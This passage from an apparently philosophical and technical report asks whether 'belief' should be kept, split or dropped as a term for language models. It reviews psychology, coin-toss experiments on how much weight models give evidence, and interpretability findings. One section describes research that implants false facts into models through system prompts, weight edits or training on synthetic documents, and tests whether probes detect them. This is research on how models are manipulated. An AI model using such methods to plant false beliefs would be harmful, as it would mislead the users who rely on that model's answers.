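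Researchers also couldn't easily keep psychological words out of their work with models. *AnthroScore* (2024), which introduced the measure that Ibrahim and Cheng adapted, notes that human-like descriptions encourage misconceptions, but that models often perform better when a prompt tells them to "think" or "imagine". A researcher who leaves "belief" out of a paper might still need similar words in the prompts.

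### Whether the concept still does scientific work

Moore accepts that "belief" may one day have to be dropped, but argues that the decision should depend on whether the concept is still useful to science. Variety among the things the word covers is not enough reason to drop it. "Liquid" covers mercury, liquid nitrogen and coffee, and scientists keep the word because all three are fluids that barely compress. Biologists also accept categories that contain subcategories.

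Moore also rejects Jenson's argument about people because the usual account of belief describes only what beliefs typically do. A state that guides someone's actions but that they never put into words could therefore be an unusual belief. Moore concedes that a concept may be this flexible because it contains distinct categories that scientists ought to separate.

Moore sets two conditions for eliminating the term. The first is that scientists have fully developed its replacements. He finds that the proposed dividing lines within human belief are less clear than critics suggest. One proposal separates states that combine freely with a person's other beliefs from states that do not, but the evidence he reviews suggests a spectrum. The second condition is that no branch of the science still needs the general term. Moore argues that developmental psychologists do need it, because some of their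 best explanations of what infants expect other people to do rely on infants representing beliefs, even where the psychologists use a different label. Whether to drop a term may also depend on the field. Most of biology has given up "innate", but immunologists still use it to distinguish the body's general defences from those it develops against particular germs.

The same could happen in research on language models. A team tracing how one network retrieves the capital of Australia loses nothing by writing "factual association", and avoids suggesting that the network would act on the fact. But to study whether two differently built assistants will give a patient the same advice, researchers need a term that applies to both. At present they can use "belief" for this, since lists of layers and probe scores don't carry over from one design to another.

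## The case for keeping the term and dividing it

A science can keep a general term for broad comparisons and add narrower ones for findings that apply to only some of the things the general term covers. Psychologists did this with "memory". Researchers who want to do the same with "belief" would still say that two differently built assistants believe the same thing, but would use a narrower term when a result held for only one kind of belief.

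### Memory and consciousness

Declarative memory holds facts and events, which people can usually put into words. Procedural memory holds skills, such as riding a bicycle. Everyday life suggests that a person can have one kind of memory for an activity without the other. As Piccinini (2009) notes in *Two Kinds of Concept*, someone who can describe how to play tennis may be unable to play it, and touch typists generally cannot recall the layout of the keyboard.

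Patients provided stronger evidence. In 1953 a surgeon treated a man's epilepsy by removing parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards the patient, known as H.M., could form almost no new memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while watching his hand in a mirror. Over three days he made fewer and fewer mistakes, although he never remembered doing the task before.

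H.M.'s case alone is a single dissociation, so a sceptic could say that tracing a star requires less memory than recalling the day's events. Barbara Knowlton and colleagues reported the reverse case in 1996. Their participants learned to forecast rain or sunshine from cards that were only partly reliable. Over the first 50 trials, patients with amnesia improved about as much as healthy people, but they remembered much less about the session. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which affects other parts of the brain, remembered the session well but did not improve. A single memory system could not easily produce both results, whichever task was harder.

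The division matters in practice, since a therapist who knew only that H.M. had a damaged memory might never try to teach him a skill. Psychologists could still keep the general term "memory", because in both kinds of memory experience leaves a lasting change that affects later behavior.

The division of consciousness rests on weaker evidence. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block separated phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like for the person having it, from access consciousness, which a state has when its content is available for reasoning and for controlling speech and action. He used the distinction to criticise an inference about blindsight. Patients with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can often guess correctly what is there. A thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water in that area, and some researchers had concluded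 from this that consciousness serves to make information available for action. Block replied that the patient lacks access to the information as well as the experience of seeing it, so the example might show only what access does.

Block had found a faulty inference that depended on the shared word, but he had no patients like Knowlton's to show that the two kinds of consciousness can occur separately. He had to imagine a case of access without experience, in which a patient learns to guess unprompted and so simply knows what is in the blind area. His example of experience without access was someone deep in conversation who suddenly notices that a drill has been running outside for some time. Block thought the person had heard the drill all along, but a critic can deny that the person experienced the sound before noticing it. Dividing a term can therefore expose a bad argument before anyone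 has shown that the division separates two states.

### When to split and when to eliminate

Machery wanted psychologists to drop the term "concept" because it covers prototypes, exemplars and theories. In *Splitting Concepts* (2006), Piccinini and Scott replied to an early version of his argument. Scarantino credits them, in *Evidence of Coordination as a Cure for Concept Eliminativism*, with the point that variety alone is not sufficient reason to eliminate a term. An elephant's parts differ greatly, but biologists can still discover many things about elephants because the parts form a whole. Someone's prototype of a dog, memories of particular dogs and theory of dogs might likewise be parts of one larger concept.

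Piccinini and Scott did think that concepts divide, but for other reasons. In their view, scientists should split a term when it covers different kinds of representation that the mind processes independently, and when they need those different kinds to explain different sets of phenomena or responses to different kinds of category. In a blog post about the paper, Piccinini proposed one such split, between concepts that explain the abilities adults share with babies and other animals and concepts that explain the use of language. He and Scott left it to future researchers to decide whether their arguments were sound.

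In a reply below the post, Machery wrote that prototypes, exemplars and theories contribute to the same abilities, but through different processes, which sometimes lead to conflicting judgments. A liquid may count as water under one process because it is clear, drinkable and found in lakes, but not under another because it is not H₂O. Machery takes such conflicts as evidence that these bodies of knowledge are not parts of one concept.

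Scarantino replies that parts can work together without always agreeing. When people hear about a raccoon altered to look exactly like a skunk, they tend to judge that it is still a raccoon. Their theory of what makes something a raccoon regularly overrides the prototype, which suggests some organisation. He thinks emotion is different, because separate mechanisms produce a sudden fright and guilt over a forgotten birthday, and he sees no larger whole that includes both.

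Piccinini gives three reasons for keeping the general term "concept" even where a split is justified. Nobody yet knows how many discoveries will hold for all concepts, one important truth about all of them might be enough to justify the word, and the proposed replacements are ambiguous and disputed. The replacements for "belief" have this last problem too, as the dispute over "instrumental knowledge" showed. The appeal to future discoveries is less persuasive, since it could be used to defend any term indefinitely. Someone who wants to keep "belief" should be able to say what its subcategories have in common now.

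In a comment on Piccinini's post, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf suggests that the different kinds of concept belong together because some mental processes operate on all of them, regardless of kind. Machery doubts that the evidence supports this. Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, argues instead that prototypes, exemplars and theories do not differ in how their information is connected in memory, which determines how and when people retrieve it. Researchers could adapt both proposals into experiments on models, for instance by checking whether a model draws conclusions in the same way from a fact it learned in training and from one it has just read.

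Researchers can also split a term too easily. In *The Argument for Concept Splitting from Language*, Piccinini counts representations of grammar as concepts. The philosopher Dan Ryder objects that if "concept" means any representation of some aspect of the world, the notion will unsurprisingly split. Similarly, if researchers use "belief" for anything inside a model that affects its answers, dividing the term would show only that models contain many different things.

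### Divisions within human belief

Some of the variety may come from the word itself. Marcus, in *'Belief' and Belief*, argues that "belief" has at least two related meanings. In his example, Jana fired a gun and says she believed it was empty. The prosecutor takes her to mean that she thought it was probably empty, and asks why she did not check. In fact she had been certain, because she had just examined a different gun by mistake. One follow-up question clears up the misunderstanding. Similarly, when an evaluator writes that a model "believes" its code is free of bugs, readers cannot tell whether she means that the model is certain of this or that it thinks this is probably true.

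Other divisions concern the states themselves. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich used the term "subdoxastic states" ("doxastic" means relating to belief) for states that help to produce a person's beliefs but are not beliefs. People are not normally aware of these states and cannot freely combine them with their beliefs in reasoning. For example, English speakers accept "a big red ball" and reject "a red big ball", although few could state the rule that size comes before colour. Suppose a speaker learns that a theory of grammar is false if English has this rule. Her own judgements follow the rule, but she will not conclude that the theory is false until someone points the rule out.

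The evidence for subdoxastic states is that people make consistent judgements without being able to say what guides them. This supports the claim that people are unaware of these states more strongly than the claim that the states are isolated from their beliefs. The evidence Moore reviewed suggested that isolation is a matter of degree.

In 2008 the philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced "alief" for a state that, as Marcus puts it, prompts someone to act as if they held a belief they do not hold. A visitor on a glass walkway above a canyon may be sure it is safe and still tremble. The reluctance to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces is another example. Paul Rozin and his colleagues, who ran the fudge experiment, also found that people were reluctant to consume sugar from a bottle labelled "sodium cyanide", even though they had put the label on themselves. In a later study, a label that read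 "not sodium cyanide" also put people off. Whatever produced the reluctance seems to have responded to the link with cyanide and, like the early truth probes, largely ignored the word "not".

A sceptic could say that these people merely had a slight doubt. Marcus describes two characters who both stay away from a fenced cliff edge, but for different reasons. Tweedledee is convinced that the fence would stop him from falling, but he has an irrational fear of falling. Tweedledum thinks the fence will probably hold but is not sure. If an engineer tested the fence in front of them, Tweedledum should go to the edge to see the view, and Tweedledee should stay where he is. If experiments confirm predictions like this, "alief" is more than a new name for doubt.

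In *The Puzzle of Belief*, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2023) ask whether there are different kinds of believing. They first respond to eliminativists who would replace talk of belief with talk of memory and perception, pointing out that people can disbelieve what they remember or perceive. Someone looking at the Müller-Lyer illusion sees two lines as different in length while believing they are equal, and many people seem to remember events that they believe never happened. Believing must therefore add something to the memory or perception. They suggest that believing an idea means processing a representation in certain ways, whatever its source. Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement reflects a similar idea.

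Several ways of processing an idea may all count as believing it. Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo propose describing these states by properties such as whether a person can adopt them at will, whether evidence constrains them and whether they change with context. If certain properties tend to occur together, each cluster is a kind of believing. They predict that the clusters will match different functions. Most beliefs keep track of the world, but others signal membership of a group or help someone find peace.

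The evidence for dividing the term includes ethnographies in which people appear to choose their religious beliefs, and work suggesting that many religious and ideological beliefs are central to people's identities without seeming especially probable to them. This is evidence that the properties of beliefs vary, but it does not yet show that those properties form clusters. As with political convictions, the variation might instead come from something else acting on ordinary beliefs.

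### Tiers and dimensions in AI models

Beckmann and Queloz divide "understanding", rather than "belief", into three kinds in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They keep the general word because they think every kind of understanding involves grasping connections. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. For example, researchers found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them, as when a small network stops relying on memorised sums and learns a general method of addition.

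State-of-the-world understanding is the closest of these to belief. The best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board. Probes could still read from its activations whether each square was empty or held a black or white disc. When the researchers flipped a disc in this internal representation, the model proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board. Othello-GPT's representation of the board changed with every move, unlike a language model's stored link between Michael Jordan and basketball, which stays fixed after training.

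Beckmann and Queloz describe models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 uses at least two pathways, one that favours sports in general and another that favours basketball in particular. Near the end of a game, Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its representation of the board, perhaps because simpler shortcuts were enough. Because a model may not understand everything in the same way, Beckmann and Queloz apply their categories to the mechanisms that perform a given task rather than to whole models.

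Researchers could not divide belief just by counting such mechanisms, since the two pathways in the basketball example jointly produce one answer. An experiment by Merullo and colleagues, which Beckmann and Queloz describe, suggests a more promising division between claims that a model retains in its weights and claims that it has only read in the current conversation. Some of a model's weights matter for many inputs, while others matter for so few that changing them barely affects its average performance. When the researchers removed the more specialised components, the model became worse at reciting text from its training data and at answering questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to answer questions about a text it was given.

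In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) notes the same difference. People can acquire a belief quickly and keep it permanently, but a model loses much of what it picks up in a conversation when the conversation ends, unless the system saves it in a memory for that user. He suggests describing belief along many dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states to support conclusions, and how much emotion it carries. He does not conclude that models have a separate kind of belief.

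Human beliefs already vary along these dimensions. Someone can change their mind about the weather quickly and without distress, while a religious belief may be part of who they are. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but do not work out what this would imply about the rest of the world. The philosopher Andy Egan suggested that such delusions lie halfway between belief and imagination. A model's states would have a different mix of features. They cover almost every subject that people write about and can combine to produce new ideas, but changing them probably does not involve the anguish that a person may feel on giving up a cherished conviction. A chess computer's states would be much narrower, since they concern only the game.

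How finely to divide a term also depends on what researchers want to explain. Shevlin compares belief with vision. Vertebrates detect light with one type of cell, while insects and molluscs can use another type that has the opposite electrical response. A biologist studying vertebrate vision would treat the first type as essential, but one comparing vision across all animals would need a definition that covers both. Similarly, a psychologist could reserve "belief" for states with the peculiarities of human belief, while someone comparing people with AI models would need a broader definition.

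Dimensions and kinds are compatible, since Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo define kinds as clusters within a space of dimensions. To test whether a model's states form clusters, researchers could take 500 claims that the model accepts and measure how far its credence in each one falls when they add good counterevidence to the prompt, and how far it moves when they change an irrelevant detail. If the results formed two separate groups, that would be some reason to speak of two kinds of belief. If they were spread evenly, two scores for each claim would be more informative than a label. Shevlin does not measure his dimensions, so evaluators cannot yet use his proposal to determine how belief-like a particular state is.

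Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" lets researchers discuss what a model takes to be true without first settling whether models really believe anything. But it applies equally to a claim in the model's weights, a claim from the current conversation and a claim the model merely accepts for the sake of acting, provided that each makes the model behave as a believer would. Readers therefore cannot tell from the term which of these an experiment has found.

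Congdon objects that the prefix "quasi-" does not even separate a language model from ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, since one could say that ELIZA has a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He feels that the two systems differ in more than degree, and thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Chalmers could reply that ELIZA's behaviour supports far fewer attributions, because its replies soon stop making sense as the actions of an agent with beliefs and desires. That would distinguish the two systems but not the different states within either of them.

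### What a subcategory has to do

A subcategory adds precision only if it tells researchers something that the general term does not. To do this it should meet four requirements.

Each subcategory of a term such as "belief" needs its own test, so that researchers can classify a state without relying on intuition. Some intervention should affect it differently from the other subcategories, as damage to the hippocampus affects declarative memory more than procedural memory. Without such a difference, tests for two subcategories may just be two ways of measuring one state. The difference must also appear beyond the dataset in which researchers first found it, since a probe can easily pick up some peculiarity of its training sentences. Finally, the subcategories must have enough in common to justify the shared name. For belief, this means that each should at least respond to information about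 whether a claim is true and influence what the model says, infers and does.

The table below, compiled for this report, applies these requirements to five possible ways of dividing belief. Most of the studies in it were not designed to separate belief into kinds.

| Candidate division | Separate tests | Different effects of an intervention | Beyond one dataset | Case for a common name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
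| Retained in the weights, or held only in the conversation | Ask again in a new conversation | Partly: removing specialised components mainly harmed answers from memory (Merullo and colleagues) | Partly: the effect extended to several kinds of task | Strong: both can inform answers and inferences |
| Belief, or acceptance (Friedman and Duede) | Change the evidence, then the stakes | Predicted, but untested | Unknown | Moderate: both guide action, but acceptance depends on the stakes |
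| Judgement of truth, or mere association (Bürger and colleagues) | Compare affirmative and negated sentences | Unknown: probes alone cannot show this | Yes: the pattern appeared in several models | Weak: an association can ignore "not" |
| Stable under a retrained probe, or under a misleading prompt (Dies and colleagues) | Use each procedure | No: retraining a probe does not change the model | Yes: sixteen models and three subjects | Unclear: both may measure one state |
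| Accepted as fact in a story, or attributed to a character (Steele and colleagues) | Ask about the facts, then about the character's belief | Partly: one intervention had little effect on answers about the facts | Partly: several models, but simple sentences | Weak: the two have different roles |

The distinction between retained and conversational beliefs is arguably the most useful division. Suppose an assistant reads a notice that a drug has been withdrawn, and a probe then shows that it represents the drug as unsafe. If an evaluator reports only that the assistant "believes" the drug is unsafe, a hospital may expect it to warn the next patient's doctor too. But if the assistant holds the claim only within that conversation, the next doctor may get the old advice. The term "conversational belief" would have prevented this mistake, unlike "quasi-belief", which doesn't specify how long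 the state lasts.

Even this division is incomplete. Merullo and colleagues' result is a single dissociation, and answering from a text may simply be easier than answering from memory. Researchers would also need to find an intervention that harms answers from a text but spares answers from memory. They could try disabling induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern by copying from earlier in the text. If that had this effect, the evidence would begin to resemble Knowlton's.

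Researchers should also study what happens when the two sources conflict, as when a prompt says that the capital of Australia has moved to Perth. A model might regularly favour the prompt if the prompt reads like a news report, but favour its training if the prompt reads like a joke. By Scarantino's standard, such a pattern would be evidence that retained and conversational beliefs belong to one larger system, and so a good reason to keep the common name.

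Dividing belief from acceptance would be important for agents that handle irreversible tasks, but someone first has to run the experiment that varies the stakes. The two measures of stability need separate names, which would not commit anyone to two kinds of belief. A belief that a model attributes to a character should have its own term and not be counted among the model's beliefs. Li and colleagues' distinction between content and weight does not belong in the table, because a single belief can have both.

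## Whether two states that give the same answer can be different beliefs

Two people can give the same answer but hold different beliefs, and the difference may show only when they get new evidence. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of a coin and someone who has seen twenty heads in forty should both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. If that toss lands heads, the first person should raise the probability to 0.60, but the second only to about 0.51.

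These numbers assume that the observer started out thinking every possible bias of the coin equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is then:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Both people's beliefs have the same content, a prediction of 0.5, but different weights. For an ideal observer, the weight is the number of tosses behind the prediction, here 2 and 40. It makes no difference whether the observer watched the tosses or read a tally of them. Li and colleagues tested whether language models work the same way.

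### Measuring the weight of a belief

They gave a model some evidence about a coin, added m new tosses, and compared how strongly the old and new evidence affected its prediction. To do this they fitted the equation:

prediction = c + aπ + Sκ

Here π is the proportion of heads in the old evidence, κ is the proportion in the new tosses, and c is a constant. The number a measures how much the prediction still depends on the old evidence, and S measures how much it depends on the new. The weight of the belief is:

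w = m × a / S

Suppose m is 16, a is 0.6 and S is 0.3. Changing the old evidence from 25 to 75 per cent heads then raises the prediction by 0.30, while the same change in the new tosses raises it by 0.15. The old evidence has twice the effect of the sixteen new tosses, so its weight is 32. A model that kept all its answers close to 0.5 might halve both effects, but the weight would still be 32.

Li and colleagues studied nine open models with between 8 and 397 billion parameters and set their beliefs in six ways.

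| Method | What the model receives | Weight for an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The tosses in order | The number of tosses |
| Summary | The numbers of heads and tails | The number of tosses |
| Report | A source's claim about the probability of heads, with the source's past accuracy | Less for an unreliable source, and none once the tosses contradict the claim |
| Instruction | An order to assume a certain probability | Unlimited |
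| Steering | A record, plus a vector that represents more heads or more tails | The same as for a record |
| Transplant | Activations from the end of a record of 64 tosses, copied into a record of 8 | 64 |

They used two readouts, the continuation and the estimate. The continuation is the probability the model gives to heads as the next outcome in the sequence. The estimate is the model's answer when asked either how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or how likely heads is on the next one. They could read continuations and change activations only in the six models they ran themselves, which had up to 32 billion parameters.

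### The same evidence in two forms

In the smallest models, the two readouts depended on different evidence. According to the slopes for Llama-3.1-8B, changing a record of 64 tosses from 25 to 75 per cent heads raised the continuation by about 0.37 but the estimate for the next hundred tosses by only 0.01. The same change in a source's claim raised the estimate by about 0.50 and the continuation by less than 0.01. This double dissociation largely disappeared in Qwen3.8-27B, where the estimate followed the record closely and the continuation also responded to the source.

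To test weight, Li and colleagues chose records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to nearly the same estimate for the next toss, then added the same 16 tosses to each. An ideal observer would change both estimates equally, but only one of the six models, Qwen3-32B, did so. In four others, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary.

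Even Qwen3-32B treated the record and the summary similarly for only one question. When it estimated the probability of heads on the next toss, 64 tosses counted as 53 in a record and 42 in a summary. When it estimated the number of heads in the next hundred tosses, they counted as 24 in a record and 128 in a summary, though an ideal observer would answer both questions from the same belief.

The nine models treated 64 tosses as if they were between 20 and 53 tosses when given a record, and between 9 and 151 when given a summary. The largest models were no more accurate than the smallest. On the next-toss question, the three largest gave records and summaries similar weights, but those weights were equivalent to only 21 to 32 tosses.

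The layout of the text also mattered. When sixteen new tosses were placed on a separate line after a record of 64, Llama-3.1-8B's continuation responded to them almost twice as strongly as it should have. When the same tosses were on the same line as the record, it did not respond to them at all.

Some of the measured weights are averages over very different answers. With Qwen3-235B, a summary of 64 tosses had a measured weight of 100 tosses for the hundred-toss question, but the model did not consistently treat the summary as if it described 100 tosses. After seeing the new tosses, it repeated the proportion in the summary in 74 per cent of its answers, while many of the other answers used the new tosses.

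These results matter for assistants that replace long records with short summaries to save space. An agent that monitors a factory might replace the results of 64 inspections with the note "16 failures in 64". Its estimate of the failure rate might stay the same, but it could overreact to the next few inspections or barely react to them. Developers could not fix this with a single correction, because the direction of the error depends on the model and the question.

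### An answer without evidence behind it

Steering can change what a model predicts without giving it any new evidence. Li and colleagues made a steering vector from coin-toss records with 75 and 25 per cent heads and added it once, at the last few tosses of a sixteen-toss record. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the continuation about as much as a real difference in the record would have.

After sixteen new tosses, at most 12 per cent of the steered change remained, compared with 42 per cent of the difference between real records. The steered change persisted when the researchers instead added a passage of the same length about a town library, so the new evidence, not just the extra text, had removed it. Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

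Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, retained 34 to 61 per cent of the steered change and 29 per cent of the natural difference. Three-quarters of its layers carry forward a running internal state instead of attending to each earlier word, which might explain why the change lasted. But the model is also newer than the other two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its design.

Attempts to add weight directly failed. The researchers subtracted the activations for 8-toss records from those for 64-toss records and added the difference to the activations for a short record. In Llama-3.1-8B, the short record still counted as only 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for the long one. Transplanting activations from the end of a long record did not transfer its weight either.

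A researcher who checked only the model's answer straight after steering might conclude that she had given it an ordinary belief. She could test this better by also giving the model contrary evidence.

### Writing out the counts

The gap between records and summaries closed when models reasoned before they answered. In the three models tested this way, 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either form. When the same models answered directly, the 64 tosses counted as 17 to 30 when given as a record and 16 to 107 when given as a summary.

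In their written reasoning, the models nearly always listed the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. Sometimes they miscounted a record. In 183 cases where Qwen3.8-27B's mistaken count would give a different answer from the correct count, the model gave the answer that followed from its mistake 179 times. So its estimate depended on the number it had written, not directly on the record.

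A source's claim provides no count to add, and the models used different rules to handle it. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the claim once it had been given some tosses, while Qwen3-32B most often calculated how likely the source was to be right.

Visible reasoning may not always be necessary. With its reasoning mode switched off, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave both records and summaries weights of 58 to 64, although it still did some reasoning on 5 per cent of the prompts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, also with reasoning off, gave records a weight of 67 to 72 and summaries 39 to 49. Outsiders cannot inspect either model to see why they differ.

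### Report, function and access

Li and colleagues distinguish three notions of an internal state. Under the report notion, two states differ if the model gives different answers when asked about them, so the test is the estimate. Under the functional notion, they differ if the model goes on to behave differently or responds differently to new tosses, so the test is the continuation, before and after those tosses. (A belief's functional role is broader, because it also includes what the believer says when asked.)

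An access notion concerns whether the model can predict its own revisions better than an observer who sees only the same text. For example, researchers could ask a model how far its estimate would move if twelve of the next sixteen tosses were heads, then show it those tosses. If the model's forecast was better than the observer's, the model would have some access to how firmly it held its belief. Li and colleagues leave this question open.

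The first two notions classify the states of small models differently. If a source tells Llama-3.1-8B that heads has a probability of 0.25 in one case and 0.75 in another, the model gives different estimates but nearly the same continuation. These are two states under the report notion but one under the functional notion. If the model instead sees a record of mostly tails in one case and mostly heads in the other, the classification is reversed, with one state under the report notion and two under the functional notion. The two notions agree more often in larger models.

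A researcher who writes that a small model "believes" heads is likely should therefore specify the readout. This might justify separate terms for what a small model reports and what guides its continuations, though the distinction would be less useful for larger models. Differences in weight do not require new kinds of belief, since researchers can report the weight as a second number.

### Why one number can still predict decisions

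Smolin and Wilder found that a single degree of belief predicts the answers of strong models, but they never gave a model new evidence about a case, so their finding doesn't rule out the need for a second number. Suppose a model puts the chance of kidney disease at 0.6 for two patients, one with a few vague symptoms and the other with years of test results. It could answer all sixteen questions identically for both patients. The difference between its two beliefs would appear only if both patients then had the same new test, which should change the first patient's probability more.

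Allowing each patient a second hidden number could not have revealed the weight, because none of the sixteen questions depended on it. The models also reasoned before they answered, and in the coin experiments reasoning made records and summaries agree. None of the questions measured a continuation. Li and colleagues say that their smaller models have at best one degree of belief for each readout.

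Researchers could combine the two studies by adding the same laboratory result to many patient profiles. If the model began with the same degree of belief about several patients but ended with different ones, depending on how much evidence each profile contained, then its degree of belief would be enough to predict its decisions but not how it revises its beliefs.

### One mechanism behind both results

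Differences in weight do not imply separate mechanisms either. Li and colleagues propose that models store no count of the evidence behind a prediction. Each time a model answers, its attention layers process the earlier text again and recompute the answer. In their account, the weight of the belief is the result of this recomputation. Similarly, a doctor might keep no running impression of how well a treatment works, but reread her notes whenever someone asked. Her confidence would then depend on how clearly she had written them.

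To test this explanation, the researchers hid the first 48 of 64 recorded tosses from the text that followed the record. Llama-3.1-8B had already processed the last 16 tosses with access to the first 48, so it could have stored a tally at those positions. But hiding the first 48 reduced the record's influence on the continuation to 34 per cent of its original level, and the weight to 29 per cent. The model evidently needed direct access to the earlier tosses.

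The other results also fit this explanation. When a model checks the earlier tosses after steering, it finds none that support the change. Once it has written out the total, it can use that number instead of working one out from a long sequence.

The explanation is still incomplete. Hiding tosses reduced content and weight together, so the test cannot rule out that weight is stored separately. The researchers ran the test on only one model, and Qwen3.8-27B can retain a steered change, which suggests that its running state may be part of the explanation. Nobody has traced the process through a model's components.

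The researchers also made seven predictions about the larger local models before running them. The predictions that the question and the form of the evidence would affect weight held in five of six cases. The more detailed predictions, such as that a summary's weight would grow more slowly than the count it gives, held in three of the eight cases they could evaluate. These results support the general claim more than they support any particular pattern.

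If the explanation is right, someone who counts mechanisms will find only one, but an interpretivist can still say that the model's beliefs differ because it responds differently to new evidence. A representationalist may have to include the activations for all the relevant earlier text in the belief, since no smaller part seems to encode the belief's weight.

### How deeply models hold implanted facts

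The coin beliefs last only as long as the text in the prompt. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of implanting false facts that developers might want a model to retain. The first put the false fact in a system prompt, using the most effective of twenty versions. The second, AlphaEdit, changed selected weights to replace one association with another. The third trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with ordinary web pages.

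They used 24 facts of varying plausibility, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible news, such as that a golfer had rejected a move to another tour. Others contradicted basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They measured the depth of each belief in three ways:

- Generality is whether the model uses the fact in related tasks. A model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might use the higher temperature in code for a smart oven, or allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.
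- Robustness is whether the belief survives scrutiny. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.
- Internal representation is whether the activations for the false fact resemble those for truths.

Prompting and training both led models to use the facts in related tasks, whereas AlphaEdit largely failed to do so. But when challenged in the debate, prompted models often abandoned the claim, while trained models usually defended it unless it was wildly implausible. Thinking for longer made little difference to a trained model. In one example, a model noted that 350°F was common advice and still decided on 450°F.

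An ordinary truth probe would not have revealed this difference, because it classified most of both the prompted and the trained claims as true. It even classified as false the facts that the prompted claims had replaced. An evaluator who relied on the probe might have expected the model to keep asserting the prompted claims in a debate.

The researchers then used a stricter probe on a smaller Llama model, training it to find any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. Slocum and colleagues point out that the model did not necessarily disbelieve the falsehoods that the probe caught. The probe seemed to rely partly on how normal a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do.

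Slocum and colleagues conclude that a prompted model does not genuinely believe the claim. It may instead have an ordinary belief with little weight, because a system prompt is one piece of text and the trained models were trained on 40,000 documents. Researchers could test this by training models on far fewer documents. If those models gave up a claim as easily as prompted models did, the two states might differ only in weight.

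*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that combines training and prompting, in which a model is trained on synthetic documents that each follow a statement of the fact they assume. It reports that the resulting beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting, but less resistant to repeated challenges than those of models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. This intermediate result is what we would expect if beliefs lay on a scale of weight, but it is weak evidence against there being two kinds of belief.

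Robustness is also an imperfect measure of belief. In the coin experiments, an ideal observer sets the right weight, so a model can hold a belief too firmly as well as too loosely. The cake example has no such standard. A model that kept answering 450°F despite good evidence against it would score well on robustness, even though a believer should respond to evidence.

The measures do not always agree. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. A single score for depth would hide this disagreement. One possible explanation is that the model accepts the law for solving problems but does not believe it.

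### States that a model can put into words

A model may also use information that it is not ready to report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) looks for the concepts that a model could put into words if the occasion arose, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It compares these concepts to the brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method for finding a direction in the activations for each word in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations along that direction makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand texts to separate a general readiness to mention a concept from the concept's use in one sentence. Typically, about 25 of these directions were active at once, and they accounted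 for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

The verbalizable part of a concept, though small, had a large effect on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then replaced part of the chosen concept with the corresponding part of another. When they replaced only the verbalizable part, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent when they replaced the much larger remainder.

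The researchers selected these directions for their effect on what the model says, so some effect on its reports was expected. Their effect on unspoken reasoning is more informative. When the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed its answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

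In another experiment, the researchers gave the model Spanish passages and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the verbalizable part of the activations for the question that followed. The model then labeled the passage French and, when asked for a famous author in the same language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish.

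The model's reports and its continuation would normally both indicate that the passage was Spanish. The intervention showed that they depended on different representations, or at least on different routes to the same information. Agreement between answers is therefore weak evidence that the same internal state produces them.

Re-reading could also explain part of this result. The researchers changed only the activations for the question, so the model could still look back at the Spanish passage when it continued the text. Another experiment avoids this problem because the intervention covered the whole prompt. The model had to continue a passage with lines of roughly equal length, which meant deciding where to break the next line.

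It broke the line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the verbalizable part of its activations. An intervention that would have changed any number in the forties to one in the sixties had no effect on the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same intervention changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, it changed the answer from F to S. The model could evidently use the length without first representing it in this verbalizable form. (The method covers only concepts that fit in one token, so the model might also have represented the length in a verbalizable form that the researchers could not detect.)

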